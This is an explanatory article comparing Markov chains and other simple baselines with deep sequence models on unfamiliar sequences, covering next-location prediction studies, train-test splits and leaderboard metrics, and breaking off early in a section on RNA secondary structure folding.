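# Simple baselines that beat deep sequence models on new kinds of input, and how benchmark leaderboards hide it

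## Markov chains, deep sequence models and what counts as a new sequence

A sequence model takes an ordered list of items, such as the places a taxi has passed or the letters of an RNA molecule, and predicts either the next item or some property of the whole list. Most of the leading models are deep neural networks, with thousands to billions of learned parameters. Researchers compare them with simple baselines, which are models with few or no learned parameters that a network ought to beat, such as a table of counts or a linear formula. The network usually wins on average, but the results are less clear on sequences unlike its training data. Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022) compared five networks with a Markov chain, which is a table of how often each place followed each other place, on taxi trips in Porto. The best network had the true next location among its top five guesses in 45.3%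 of cases, against 30.9% for the chain. But on the trips that were least familiar by one of three measures, the chain led by 11.3% to 10.3%.

### A Markov chain by hand

A first-order Markov chain rests on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one, so that the rest of the history can be dropped:

P(next | whole history) ≈ P(next | current state)

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, estimate these probabilities by counting transitions and then normalising the counts. Suppose the training data hold three trips by one traveller:

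1. home → station → office → café
2. home → station → market → home
3. café → station → office → gym

Each trip contains three transitions, so there are nine in total. Station follows home twice, office follows station twice, and market follows station once. The other four transitions occur once each. Normalising divides each count by its row total, so that every row adds up to one.

| Current place | Next place, counts | Next place, probabilities |
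|---|---|---|
| home | station 2 | station 1 |
| station | office 2, market 1 | office 0.67, market 0.33 |
| office | café 1, gym 1 | café 0.5, gym 0.5 |
| market | home 1 | home 1 |
| café | station 1 | station 1 |
| gym | none | none |

If the traveller is now at the station, the chain predicts the office, with probability two-thirds. The probability of a longer route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Starting from the café, the route station → market → home gets 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, although none of the three trips followed it. The chain can therefore join familiar transitions into a new route. Luca and colleagues chose it as their baseline because they think it cannot generalise and merely summarises the training data, which is slightly too strong.

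A Markov chain handles transitions poorly if they never occurred in its data. In these trips, market never follows office, so the chain gives that step probability zero, even if it is an ordinary errand. The gym appears only at the end of a trip, so its row has no counts from which to calculate probabilities. The harbour appears in no trip, so it has no row. For the gym and the harbour, the chain needs a fallback, commonly the most frequent destination overall (here the station, with three of the nine arrivals). The usual repair for the zero is smoothing, which shifts a little probability from transitions in the data to those absent from it.

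Real tables have the same gaps. Jurafsky and Martin count word pairs in 9,332 spoken queries about restaurants in Berkeley, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. "Want" follows 827 of the 2,533 occurrences of "i". But even among eight words they chose because the words go together, half of the 64 possible pairs never occur.

### Longer context and the size of the table

A first-order chain ignores where a traveller was before the current place. A second-order chain conditions on the last two places, so it can distinguish someone who reached the station from home from someone who came from the café, and the two may be going to different places. In text the gain from this extra context is large. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity on 1.5 million further words. Perplexity is roughly the number of words that remain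 likely at each step, so lower is better. It was 962 with no context, 170 with one word of context and 109 with two.

The drawback of a Markov chain is the size of its table. With V possible states and k steps of context, there are V^k possible histories, and each needs its own row of V cells. The number of rows grows as follows for the 8,524 locations in the Porto data and the 29,066 distinct words in Shakespeare.

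| Steps of context | Rows, Porto taxis | Rows, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,524 | 29,066 |
| 2 | 73 million | 844 million |
| 3 | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹³ |

Shakespeare's works contain only 884,647 words. Even the one-step table has 844 million cells, so at most about one cell in a thousand can hold a count. Storage is a smaller problem, because counts can be computed on demand. Jurafsky and Martin describe a project, infini-gram, that does this from 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without ever building the full table. The bigger problem is that most long histories occur once or not at all, and a row based on a single occurrence can only repeat the word that followed it. Jurafsky and Martin's Shakespeare model with three words of context produced the line "It cannot be but so", which appears word for word in *King John*. This is memorisation, getting an answer by reproducing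 a training sequence, and a count table becomes more prone to it as its context grows.

### What networks add, and the other simple baselines

A recurrent neural network replaces the row of the table with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. In the basic version the update is h_i = tanh(W x_i + U h_{i−1} + b), where x_i is a vector standing for the current item, h_{i−1} is the previous hidden state, and training sets the values of W, U and b. The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, so the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the context. A transformer instead uses attention. For each position it computes a weight for every earlier position and takes the weighted average of their vectors, so an item from far back can count as much as the latest one. The best network on the Porto data, STAN, uses attention over a person's past and current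 trips. In both recurrent networks and transformers, two cafés with similar visitors can end up with similar vectors, and then the data on one café also shape the predictions for the other, whereas a count table estimates each row separately. This sharing is the main reason to expect a network to do better on unfamiliar sequences.

There is evidence that the sharing works, at least in part. Cazzaro, Quattoni and Carreras (2022), in *Are Deep Sequence Classifiers Good at Non-Trivial Generalization?*, cut protein sequences into segments of five amino acids and trained three models to pick out the segments of one rare protein family: a recurrent network, a transformer, and a recurrent model with linear activations. They then checked how well each model's outputs ranked short subsequences by their frequency in that family. All three did better than a baseline that stored the training counts,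 although the baseline caught up as the training set grew from 400 to 8,000 sequences. The baseline could not rank subsequences absent from training, while the models ranked them with some success, though not very accurately. So networks can go beyond their training sequences, but a baseline that only memorises is a weak comparison on that test. A simple model with any rule for unseen cases would have been harder to beat.

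Markov chains suit data with a fixed set of discrete states. Elsewhere researchers use other simple baselines.

| Baseline | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same value every time, often the training average | every cell responds as the average cell did |
| Most frequent | the commonest answer in the training data | always "station" |
| Seasonal naive | the value at the same point in the last season | power demand at 3 p.m. tomorrow equals demand at 3 p.m. today |
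| Linear | a weighted sum of the inputs | next hour's demand as a weighted sum of the past 24 hours |
| Additive | the sum of effects measured one at a time | if silencing gene A lowers a protein by 2 units and gene B by 3, silencing both lowers it by 5 |

### Four ways for a sequence to be new

A test sequence may be a new arrangement of familiar parts, or it may contain a part that the training data lack. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction precise by splitting each question into its question word, verb, named entities and remaining phrases. A test question overlaps with the training set if a single training question contains all its parts. It is a new arrangement if all its parts appear in the training set but never together in one question. For example, the training set includes a question about when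 the next episode of *Fairy Tail* comes out, and the test set includes the same question about *Scandal*. A question has an unseen part if it names something that no training question names, such as the song "The Glory of Love" in a question about who wrote it.

Whether new arrangements or unseen names are harder depends on the model. On a set of real Google queries, BART, which answers from its parameters alone, gave the exact answer to 76% of overlapping questions, 6% of new arrangements and 3% of questions with an unseen name. FiD, which first retrieves passages from Wikipedia, scored 79%, 40% and 48%. New arrangements were harder than unseen names for FiD because retrieval supplies facts about an unfamiliar name. T5-11B, a much larger network without retrieval, scored 17% on new arrangements, and 63% of its answers to them also appeared in the training data.

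In data from a later period, the right answer can change even when every part of the input is familiar. "Who is the prime minister?" contains no unusual word, but its answer can soon go out of date. Data from a new group differs in who produced it. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Each person's recordings share features of their own, so testing on another recording from someone in the training set is no substitute for testing on one from someone new.

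Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on language models, write the distribution of inputs x and outputs y as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). New arrangements and new parts change p(x), the mix of input sequences. A later period or a new group may also change p(y | x), the distribution of what follows a given sequence. You can't tell from the Markov table that this has happened, because the row for the station is still full, even though its numbers come from last year or from other people. A network can't detect the change either unless there is some sign of it in the input.

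Researchers call a test input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source, group, period or pattern than the training data, but the boundary isn't sharp. Liu and colleagues count all their questions as in-distribution because the training and test questions came from the same source, yet every model they tested scored far lower on new questions than on those that overlapped with the training data.

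### Splits, and what a leaderboard reports

How the test data differ from the training data depends on how researchers divide the records. In a random split, they shuffle the records and set some aside, perhaps a fifth, for testing. According to Hupkes and colleagues, the only common requirement in language research for decades was that training and test data should differ, and researchers typically met it with a random split.

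A temporal split trains on earlier records and tests on later ones. *Cross-validation*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, illustrates this with six observations in time order. The first split trains on the first three observations and tests on the fourth, the next trains on the first four and tests on the fifth, and so on. The guide warns against shuffling news articles because test articles will then resemble training articles published around the same time, which makes the score too high.

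A held-out group split keeps whole groups out of training. For example, ten records might come from three people, who contribute three, three and four records. One round trains on the first two people's records and tests on the third person's, and later rounds hold out the others in turn. A random split of the same records would probably put some of each person's data in both the training and test sets.

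Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new when the model is in use before choosing how to split the data. They point out that for a claim about new people, 600 stretches of EEG from 30 subjects count as 30 independent units. Repeating a random split many times makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure how well the model works on new people.

How the data are split can change which model wins. *Refnd* (2026) compares a small neural network with a linear model at predicting how strongly short protein chains act against microbes. Under a random split, the network leads, with a correlation of 0.664 against 0.599 between predicted and true values. A split that separates similar chains narrows the lead to 0.575 against 0.553, and under a stricter version the linear model is slightly ahead. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compares models of cascades, the chains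 along which content spreads from user to user. When the data are split in time order, a different model comes first on one dataset, APS. On three others, the winner stays the same but the lower rankings change.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, finds that random splits are adequate for typical benchmark data without time structure but seriously inflate scores where the data drift. In its one test of grouped data, which used advertising clicks, the random split raised the score by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most public datasets lose their identity columns before release, so that small figure is weak evidence about groups in general.

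A temporal split doesn't guarantee unfamiliar sequences either. Luca and colleagues sorted each user's trips by time, trained on the first 70%, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the last 20%. The same users therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and since people repeat their routines, many test trips closely match training trips.

A leaderboard ranks models by one score on one fixed test set, and so it carries over whatever the split put there. In next-location prediction the score is usually ACC@k:

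ACC@k = (test cases with the true location among the top k guesses) / (all test cases)

ACC@5 counts a prediction as correct if the true next location is among the model's five guesses. In the six-place town above, five random guesses would usually succeed. With Porto's 8,524 locations, they would score only about 0.0006, so both the chain's 0.309 and the network's 0.453 are far above chance. The score ignores the order of the guesses and gives no credit for near misses, such as a neighbouring street. It also depends on the test set. Hupkes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gorman and Bedrick in which language-processing models did much worse on new random splits of the data than on the standard split used for their published scores.

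## Predicting where people go next

Most people return to the same few places at much the same times, so a model can predict their movements well by repeating their past trips. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, audited statistical and deep predictors of people's next location and found strong signs of memorisation for up to 85% of the training trips in some settings. Planners often care about unfamiliar trips, but a model that only reproduces old ones can't estimate how a new shopping centre would change traffic or where a first-time visitor will go.

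Two studies have grouped test trips by how much they overlap with the training data and scored predictors on each group. Massimiliano Luca, Luca Pappalardo and Bruno Lepri worked on both, so the studies are not independent.

### Five networks and a Markov chain

Luca and colleagues use five public datasets in their preprint, including the Porto taxi trips. Three contain check-ins, which people post on a social network when they visit a venue, and two contain GPS traces from taxis.

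| Dataset | Type | Users | Locations | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | check-ins | 5,300 | 125,771 | 72,593 |
| Foursquare New York | check-ins | 4,390 | 13,960 | 12,519 |
| Foursquare Tokyo | check-ins | 935 | 21,394 | 34,662 |
| Porto | taxis | 500 | 8,524 | 94,214 |
| San Francisco | taxis | 500 | 9,321 | 103,120 |

A "user" in the taxi data is a vehicle, and its passengers decide where it goes. Luca and colleagues split each user's records into trips at gaps of more than 72 hours, so a trip can last several days. They also dropped users with fewer than five trips. The New York row doesn't fit that rule, because it has 4,390 users but fewer than 21,950 trips, the minimum at five trips each.

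The simplest of the five networks is a plain recurrent network (RNN). ST-RNN adds transition matrices that depend on time and distance. DeepMove processes the current trip with a recurrent network and applies attention to the person's earlier trips. LSTPM has separate components for long-term habits and recent movements, and STAN applies attention to both the places and the times of visits. Luca and colleagues trained all five with the configuration from the DeepMove paper and don't describe tuning them separately, so some may have performed below their potential. The simple baseline was a first-order Markov chain.

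### Three measures of overlap

Luca and colleagues measured overlap in three ways, each of which compares a test trip with every training trip and keeps the highest score. Suppose the training data are the three trips behind the earlier Markov table, and the test trip is home → office → station → café. Its closest match on all three measures is the first training trip, home → station → office → café.

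**Jaccard similarity** ignores order. It divides the number of places the two trips share by the number of places that appear in either. Here both trips visit the same four places, so the score is 4/4 = 1.

**Longest common subtrajectory (LCST)** finds the longest list of places that occurs in the same order in both trips, and divides the list's length by the length of the test trip. The recursive formula allows gaps between the places, though the name may sound like it requires an unbroken stretch. Here home → office → café occurs in both trips, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

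**Overlap from the end (OFE)** starts at the last place of each trip and counts matches backwards until the first mismatch. Both trips end at the café, but the place before it is the station in one and the office in the other, so only the café counts and the score is 1/4 = 0.25.

Luca and colleagues then sorted the test trips into five bins, from 0–20% to 80–100% overlap. This trip would land in the top bin by Jaccard, in the 60–80% bin by LCST and in the 20–40% bin by OFE. Although the trip counts as fully familiar by Jaccard, a Markov chain would fail on every step of it, because nobody in the training data went from home to the office, from the office to the station or from the station to the café.

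The Jaccard formula in the preprint contains a mistake. It reads

(|P ∪ R| − |P ∩ R|) / |P ∪ R|

where P is the set of places in the training trip and R the set in the test trip. This is the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets, while the text describes a score of 1 as full overlap. Taking the maximum of a distance would pick out the least similar training trip. With tens of thousands of training trips, almost every test trip would share no place with at least one of them, and nearly all would fall into the top bin. Luca and colleagues report that Jaccard and LCST sort the trips in similar ways, so they presumably computed the similarity and misprinted the formula.

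Between 43% and 72% of test trips, depending on the dataset, share at least half their points with a training trip. High overlap is more common in the taxi data than in the check-in data. Far more trips fall in the lowest bin under OFE than under the other two measures, because a single mismatch near the end stops the count.

### Who wins on the least familiar trips

Accuracy rises steeply with overlap for every model. On the New York check-ins, STAN's ACC@5 rises from 0.238 in the lowest OFE bin to 0.992 in the highest. Luca and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly memorise and do worse on novel trips than simpler baselines such as the Markov chain.

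The rise alone is weak evidence of memorisation. Trips that resemble nothing in the training data are often irregular and would be harder for any method to predict, so the comparison with the chain matters more. The table below makes that comparison for the 0–20% bin, using scores from the preprint's appendix. Each cell gives the chain's ACC@5, then that of STAN, the best network in all 15 cases, and then how many of the five networks the chain beats.

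| Dataset | Jaccard | LCST | OFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 0.108, 0.124 (1) | 0.013, 0.051 (1) | 0.099, 0.119 (1) |
| Foursquare New York | 0.045, 0.076 (2) | 0.102, 0.186 (0) | 0.230, 0.238 (3) |
| Foursquare Tokyo | 0.043, 0.051 (3) | 0.096, 0.129 (0) | 0.199, 0.181 (5) |
| Porto | 0.113, 0.103 (5) | 0.274, 0.329 (0) | 0.286, 0.411 (0) |
| San Francisco | 0.169, 0.201 (0) | 0.194, 0.223 (0) | 0.231, 0.293 (0) |

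The chain beats all five networks in two of the 15 combinations of city and metric (Porto by Jaccard and Tokyo by OFE). Its margins over STAN in those two are 0.010 and 0.018, and the table includes no measure of uncertainty. In six other combinations, the chain beats only some of the networks, mostly the weaker ones. In the remaining seven, including all three for San Francisco, it loses to every network.

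Even the partial wins overstate the effect of novelty. The chain beats the network in the lowest-overlap bin in 21 of the 75 pairings, but in 11 of those it also leads on the whole test set. For example, it beats the plain RNN on the full test sets of all three check-in datasets. The network leads on the full test set but loses on the unfamiliar trips in only the other ten pairings, and five of those are the Porto result.

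The New York check-ins sorted by LCST show the opposite pattern. The Markov chain beats all five networks in each of the four bins above 20%, with the widest gap in the 60–80% bin (0.858 to 0.636), but it loses to all five on the least familiar trips.

Two other claims in the preprint are too strong. Luca and colleagues write that accuracy is at most 5% on unseen trips and at least 90% on trips with high overlap. In their appendix, the networks' scores in the lowest-overlap bin range from 1.1% to 41.1%, and only 11 of the 75 are at or below 5%. In the highest-overlap bin they range from 53.9% to 99.6%, and no model reaches 70% on Porto.

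In 12 of the 15 combinations, STAN's lead over the chain is smaller in the lowest bin than on the whole test set. This is partly because all scores are low in that bin, which leaves less room for a gap. But the full-test lead is a poor guide to the lead on unfamiliar trips. In Porto, the full-test lead is 0.144, while the lead on unfamiliar trips is 0.125, 0.055 or −0.010, depending on the measure.

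### Reranking with the laws of mobility

Luca and colleagues also tried to repair the networks. When a network is unsure, it gives many places low and similar scores, and the order among them is close to arbitrary. They added a small second network that rescores the candidates using three regularities from research on human movement:

- People prefer short distances. The input is the average distance between a person's consecutive locations.
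- Visits to a place fall off with distance and visiting frequency. With r for the distance and f for the number of visits, the probability of going there is proportional to 1/(rf)^γ. Fitting the data gave γ = 1.6. The input is the five most probable places under this rule.
- People divide into returners, who mostly move between a few places, and explorers, who range more widely. The input is 0 for a returner and 1 for an explorer.

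The reranker combines these inputs with the original network's score for a candidate place and outputs the probability that the person goes there next. To train it, Luca and colleagues paired each correct place with 20 randomly chosen wrong ones.

Every network improved in the 0–20% bin, on every dataset and by every measure. In the 80–100% bin the largest gain was 0.12%, so nearly all the benefit went to the trips on which the networks were weakest. The largest relative gain was 96.15%, a figure given in the abstract and in the journal version, *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023). In the preprint, this was the gain for the plain RNN on the New York check-ins under the Jaccard measure, where ACC@5 rose from 0.026 to 0.051. The network still missed about 19 trips in 20, and the unaided chain had scored 0.045 on the same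 trips. The largest absolute gain in the lowest bin was 0.071, for ST-RNN on New York under the OFE measure.

Reranking reduces the chain's wins in the lowest bin from 21 to eight. Five of those are on Porto by Jaccard, where even the reranked STAN scores 0.111, just below the chain's 0.113. Luca and colleagues do not report results for a reranked chain, though the same three inputs could rescore a chain's candidates too. Their results therefore show that simple rules about distance and habit help a network on unfamiliar trips, but not whether the network is needed once those rules are in place.

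### Borrowing from other people's trips

A person's own history doesn't help predict where they will go from a place they have never left before. In *DRIVES Markovian*, a published set of count tables for a next-location benchmark, the main table lists where each participant went next from each starting point in the training data. The list includes the true destination for only 45% of the test trips, so no ordering of it could do better than that. Adding tables pooled over all participants and others keyed to the hour or the previous stop raised coverage to 64%. But the share of trips with the right answer in the top five rose only from 45% to 48%, and the share with the right answer in first place fell from 29% to 26%. Other people's trips add missing destinations, along with many wrong ones.

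Researchers tried pooling data across users before deep networks became the standard approach. Hawelka, Sitko and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Prediction of Individual Mobility Traces for Users with Short Data History*, predicted the movements of 10 million roaming mobile phone users in a European country, many of them tourists with only short records. Their method, which draws on other users' sequences, was significantly more accurate on average than Markov models of each user's own data.

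Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing individual and collective behaviors to predict out-of-routine mobility*, studied how much weight to give a person's own behavior and how much to give collective behavior when predicting where that person goes next. They used phone GPS records from New York, Boston, Seattle, Phoenix and New Orleans between 3 January and 1 March 2020. Across the whole project, about two million people had agreed to share their locations anonymously. The researchers divided each city into tiles of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres and treated each day's stops as one trip. They trained on the oldest 80% of each person's trips and tested on the newest 20%.

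They compared three predictors, none with any learned parameters beyond its counts. The individual chain, I, is a first-order Markov chain built from one person's trips. The collective chain, C, is a first-order Markov chain built from everyone's trips. The mixture, M, combines them:

M = (1 − S) × I + S × C

The weight S comes from the person's own record at the current place. It is the entropy of their next destinations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

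S = −Σ I_k log(I_k) / log(L)

I_k is the probability that the person goes to place k next, estimated from their own trips, and L is the number of distinct places they have visited. If they always go to the same place from here, S is 0 and the crowd has no effect on M. If there is no record of them leaving this place, Bontorin and colleagues set S to 1, and M depends only on the crowd.

Take the traveller from the earlier Markov table, who is now at the station. I gives the office 0.667 and the market 0.333. The entropy is 0.637, and dividing by log 6 for the six places gives S = 0.355. Suppose the crowd goes from the station to the stadium half the time, to the office 30% of the time and to the market 20%. Then M gives:

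- office: 0.645 × 0.667 + 0.355 × 0.3 = 0.536
- market: 0.645 × 0.333 + 0.355 × 0.2 = 0.286
- stadium: 0.355 × 0.5 = 0.178

The stadium is now a possible answer, although this traveller has never been there.

One weakness of the formula is that entropy measures how spread out the past destinations are but ignores how many trips there were. In the same example, the traveller left the market once, for home. One destination means zero entropy, so M predicts home with full confidence and gives the crowd no weight.

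### Results in New York and four other cities

The table gives ACC@5 in New York, on the full test set and by LCST overlap.

| Model | Full test | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, individual | 0.588 | 0.065 | 0.347 | 0.616 | 0.849 | 0.981 |
| C, collective | 0.509 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.473 | 0.581 | 0.733 |
| M, mixture | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.483 | 0.671 | 0.855 | 0.953 |

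The individual chain almost always fails on the least familiar trips, while the collective chain gets two in five right. On the most familiar trips, the individual chain is nearly perfect and the collective chain misses more than a quarter. The mixture is best on the trips in between and on the full test set. It does worse than the collective chain on the least familiar trips, perhaps because it still gives weight to personal records that are short or no longer apply.

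The other cities show the same pattern. The collective chain (C) leads in the lowest bin in all five, scoring from 0.358 in Phoenix to 0.485 in New Orleans, while the individual chain (I) scores 0.044 to 0.065. In the highest bin, I beats M in every city, by 0.028 to 0.080. Bontorin and colleagues put I's lead over M at around 1%, but the gaps in their own table are larger. In New Orleans, C beats I even on the full test set, by 0.628 to 0.545.

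These scores are far above those in the lowest bins of Luca and colleagues, where the best result by LCST was 0.329. One reason may be that the two studies define new trips differently. Luca and colleagues compare a test trip with the training trips of every user, while the formula in the later study compares it only with the same person's earlier trips. A visit to the airport may be new for the person but common in the city, and a table of everyone's trips predicts such visits well. In the first study, a low similarity score means that a trip is unlike any user's training trips, so the pooled chain's success in the second study doesn't carry over to such trips.

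In Boston, C is most accurate from tiles where most people go to the same few places. For each tile, Bontorin and colleagues computed how evenly the crowd spreads over its next destinations, and the correlation between this and C's accuracy from that tile was −0.86. The tiles where C does best cluster downtown and around Logan airport. Central tiles also have more data, which could by itself explain the result, but the advantage of central areas remained when the researchers trimmed the busier tiles down to the median number of transitions. The method still needs a large pool of trips, and they note that some regions have too little data to build the collective table.

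### The recurrent network on the same trips

Bontorin and colleagues also trained an RNN. On the full test set, it scored 2% below M in Seattle and 4% below in the other four cities. In the main text of the earlier preprint with the same title (Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues, 2024), the RNN is 1% to 2% ahead of M, but in the supplement's table it is behind in all three cities then in the study. The difference is small and its sign depends on the version, so it is best read as a tie.

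Sorting by overlap brings out much larger differences. These are the preprint's figures for New York:

| Model | Full test | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, collective | 0.503 | 0.416 | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.546 | 0.698 |
| M, mixture | 0.678 | 0.376 | 0.468 | 0.637 | 0.817 | 0.948 |
| RNN | 0.649 | 0.169 | 0.328 | 0.599 | 0.925 | 0.979 |

On the least familiar trips, the collective chain is right about two and a half times as often as the RNN. The gaps are similar in Boston (0.468 against 0.155) and Seattle (0.395 against 0.148). The RNN is clearly better above 60% overlap. When the researchers used smaller tiles, about 150 metres across, all the New York scores in the lowest-overlap bin fell, but the collective chain still scored 0.221 to the RNN's 0.108.

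This is much stronger evidence for a simple baseline than the 2022 table offers, but the baseline was compared with a weak network, an Elman RNN, which is the basic recurrent design and has no attention over past trips. In the study by Luca and colleagues, the plain RNN had the lowest full-test score of the five networks on every dataset. A better network would presumably do better here too, though perhaps not by enough to match the baseline. The largest gain from the plain RNN to STAN in any of the earlier study's lowest bins was 0.054, and the gap in New York is 0.247. The datasets differ, so this is only a rough guide.

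C uses only the current place, so a recurrent network trained on everyone's trips could in principle learn the same table. The network scored less than half as much as C on these trips, which suggests that training pushed it towards repeating familiar routes, or that it was poorly trained. Bontorin and colleagues tuned its learning rate, layer sizes and number of training epochs, so poor training isn't the obvious explanation.

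Bontorin and colleagues also excluded trips with exactly zero overlap from the lowest bin because, on average, 64% of the moves in such trips start and end in the same tile. The exclusion didn't favour the collective chain (C). In New York, C scores 0.688 on the excluded trips, compared with 0.662 for M and 0.048 for I, and adding them back would have raised C's score in the lowest bin from 0.416 to 0.468. The supplement gives no RNN score for these trips, so the network's performance on the most extreme cases is unknown.

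### After March 2020

The pandemic changed almost everyone's habits, which provided a test for the three chains. Bontorin and colleagues trained them on trips from before the lockdowns and tested them on each month from March to August 2020. The table shows the first and last of the five periods.

| City | I, Mar–Apr | I, Jul–Aug | C, Mar–Apr | C, Jul–Aug | M, Mar–Apr | M, Jul–Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
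| New York | 0.481 | 0.288 | 0.545 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.573 |
| Boston | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.636 | 0.618 | 0.699 | 0.641 |
| Seattle | 0.423 | 0.234 | 0.584 | 0.548 | 0.652 | 0.584 |
| Phoenix | 0.396 | 0.216 | 0.529 | 0.476 | 0.620 | 0.529 |
| New Orleans | 0.362 | 0.213 | 0.618 | 0.556 | 0.677 | 0.593 |

The individual chain lost about 44% of its accuracy between the first period and the last. The collective chain lost much less, and the mixture stayed ahead of both in every city and every month. Bontorin and colleagues report average declines of 4.5% for the collective chain and 5.3% for the mixture, but their table implies declines of about 7% and 12% across the five cities. In New York, the mixture's lead over the collective chain shrank from 0.112 to 0.054 over the months because the personal records it uses had become out of date.

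The test supports pooling, but it doesn't show how networks perform, because the published table contains only the three chains. It also lacks a control for ordinary change. People change jobs, homes and gyms every year, so a personal table from January would have been somewhat out of date by August even without a pandemic. Synthetic data could supply this comparison. Hong, Xin and colleagues propose generating movement data under controlled interventions and using it to evaluate next-location networks in *A causal intervention framework for synthesizing mobility data*.

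### Transformers and language models

Both studies used networks that are now several years old, and newer models have mostly been tested in other ways. *MoveGPT* (2025), a foundation model for movement data, includes a Markov chain in its results table, next to recurrent networks, a transformer and several pretrained models. But the table lists scores by city, so it doesn't show how the models compare on trips with low overlap.

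*Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agents* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMob, which uses a large language model to predict a person's next location without any training on movement data. In routine cases, where the person's history has a dominant location for the given weekday and hour, the system returns that location. In ambiguous cases, the language model calls tools that summarise recent movements, past behaviour, the chance of staying put and the distance to each candidate location. It can request more evidence for up to ten rounds before it answers.

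To see what the language model adds, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a fixed statistical rule that used the same tools. On the ambiguous cases in BW, a set of phone records from the Tokyo area, the rule ranked the right location first in 30.65% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 48.62%. The more complex model did much better on these hard cases, but a case can be ambiguous without being new. Someone who spends half their Saturdays at one familiar place and half at another is hard to predict, even though all their trips overlap completely with their past. Chen and colleagues also restricted BW and a second dataset, YJMob100K, to the 100 most active users, who have the longest histories.

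The full results are mixed. The table gives the share of cases in which each model's first guess was right.

| Dataset | DeepMove | Transformer | AgentMob with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BW | 72.13% | 73.04% | 71.42% |
| YJMob100K | 31.52% | 33.12% | 33.14% |
| Shanghai | 20.50% | 22.00% | 33.50% |

AgentMob's clear win is in Shanghai, where the data cover only eight days and the trained networks had little to learn from. That test has only 200 cases, of which AgentMob got 67 right and the transformer got 44. In BW, 71.4% of transitions are stays, in which the person's next location is the same as the current one. If the test cases have the same mix, always predicting the current location would score about 71%, level with AgentMob and within two points of the transformer. Chen and colleagues don't list that rule among their baselines.

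The Markov chain is at a more basic disadvantage in a new city, because a count table built from other cities has no rows for places there. It can't compete without local data. *MoveFM-R* (2025) combines a movement model with a language model, and its tests include training on three cities and predicting in a fourth. It describes each location by its meaning, in a vocabulary shared across cities, so it can apply what it learned about stations in the old cities to a station in the new one. In those tests QT-Mob, another model that builds on a language model, clearly beat TrajMoE, which learns from location sequences alone. A rule that needs no local history, such as one that favours nearby and popular places, would be a fairer simple baseline.

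## Folding RNA from families the model has not seen

The standard baseline for RNA folding uses a table of measured energies for small structural motifs that recur in all RNAs, so it can predict a structure even for a molecule unlike any known one. Neural networks easily beat it on RNAs related to their training data. On unrelated RNAs, the results as of 2026 depend on the test. When researchers hold out each of nine well-studied RNA families in turn, the newest networks beat the baseline on all but one. But the energy method ties with or beats most networks on a much wider range of unfamiliar groups, and on solved structures that resemble no known family.

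### Base pairs and the F1 score

An RNA molecule is a strand built from four kinds of base, A, C, G and U. It folds back on itself as bases pair up, A with U, G with C and sometimes G with U. The list of pairs, called the secondary structure, largely determines the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Sequencing an RNA is quick and cheap, but working out its structure in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so researchers try to predict the pairs from the sequence.

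The usual score is F1, which penalises both missed pairs and false ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pairs the model predicts correctly, FP is the number of predicted pairs that don't exist, and FN is the number of real pairs it misses. If an RNA has ten pairs and a model predicts eight, six of them correctly, F1 is 12 / (12 + 2 + 4) = 0.67. Some studies also count a predicted pair as correct if one end is off by one position, so F1 values from different studies aren't always comparable.

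### Finding the fold with the lowest energy

The energy method assumes that an RNA settles into its most stable fold, the one with the lowest free energy. Checking every possible fold would take far too long, so programs use dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of the strand first and reuses the answers for longer ones. Illman, Szikszai and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable RNA Secondary Structure Extraction for Deep Learning*, write out a simple version that adds up scores for pairs:

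S[i, j] = max( S[i+1, j] + a_ii , max_k ( S[i+1, k−1] + S[k+1, j] + a_ik ) )

S[i, j] is the best score for the stretch from base i to base j. Base i either stays unpaired, which adds a_ii to the score, or pairs with some base k, which adds a_ik and splits the remaining bases into those between i and k and those after k.

If each pair scores one point, an unpaired base scores nothing, and any loop must have at least three bases, the best possible score for the strand GGAAACC is 2. The second G can pair with the first C, so S[2, 6] = 1. The first G can then pair with the last C around that stretch, so S[1, 7] = 1 + 1 = 2.

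Programs such as RNAstructure and RNAfold use energies instead of points. In their nearest-neighbour model, a fold's energy is the sum of the energies of its stacks of adjacent pairs and its loops and junctions. Suppose a stack of two G–C pairs contributes −3 units and the loop contributes +5. GGAAACC has one stack, so its energy is −3 + 5 = +2 when folded and 0 when open. It therefore stays open, although folding would give it more pairs. GGGAAACCC has two stacks, for a total of −6 + 5 = −1, so it folds.

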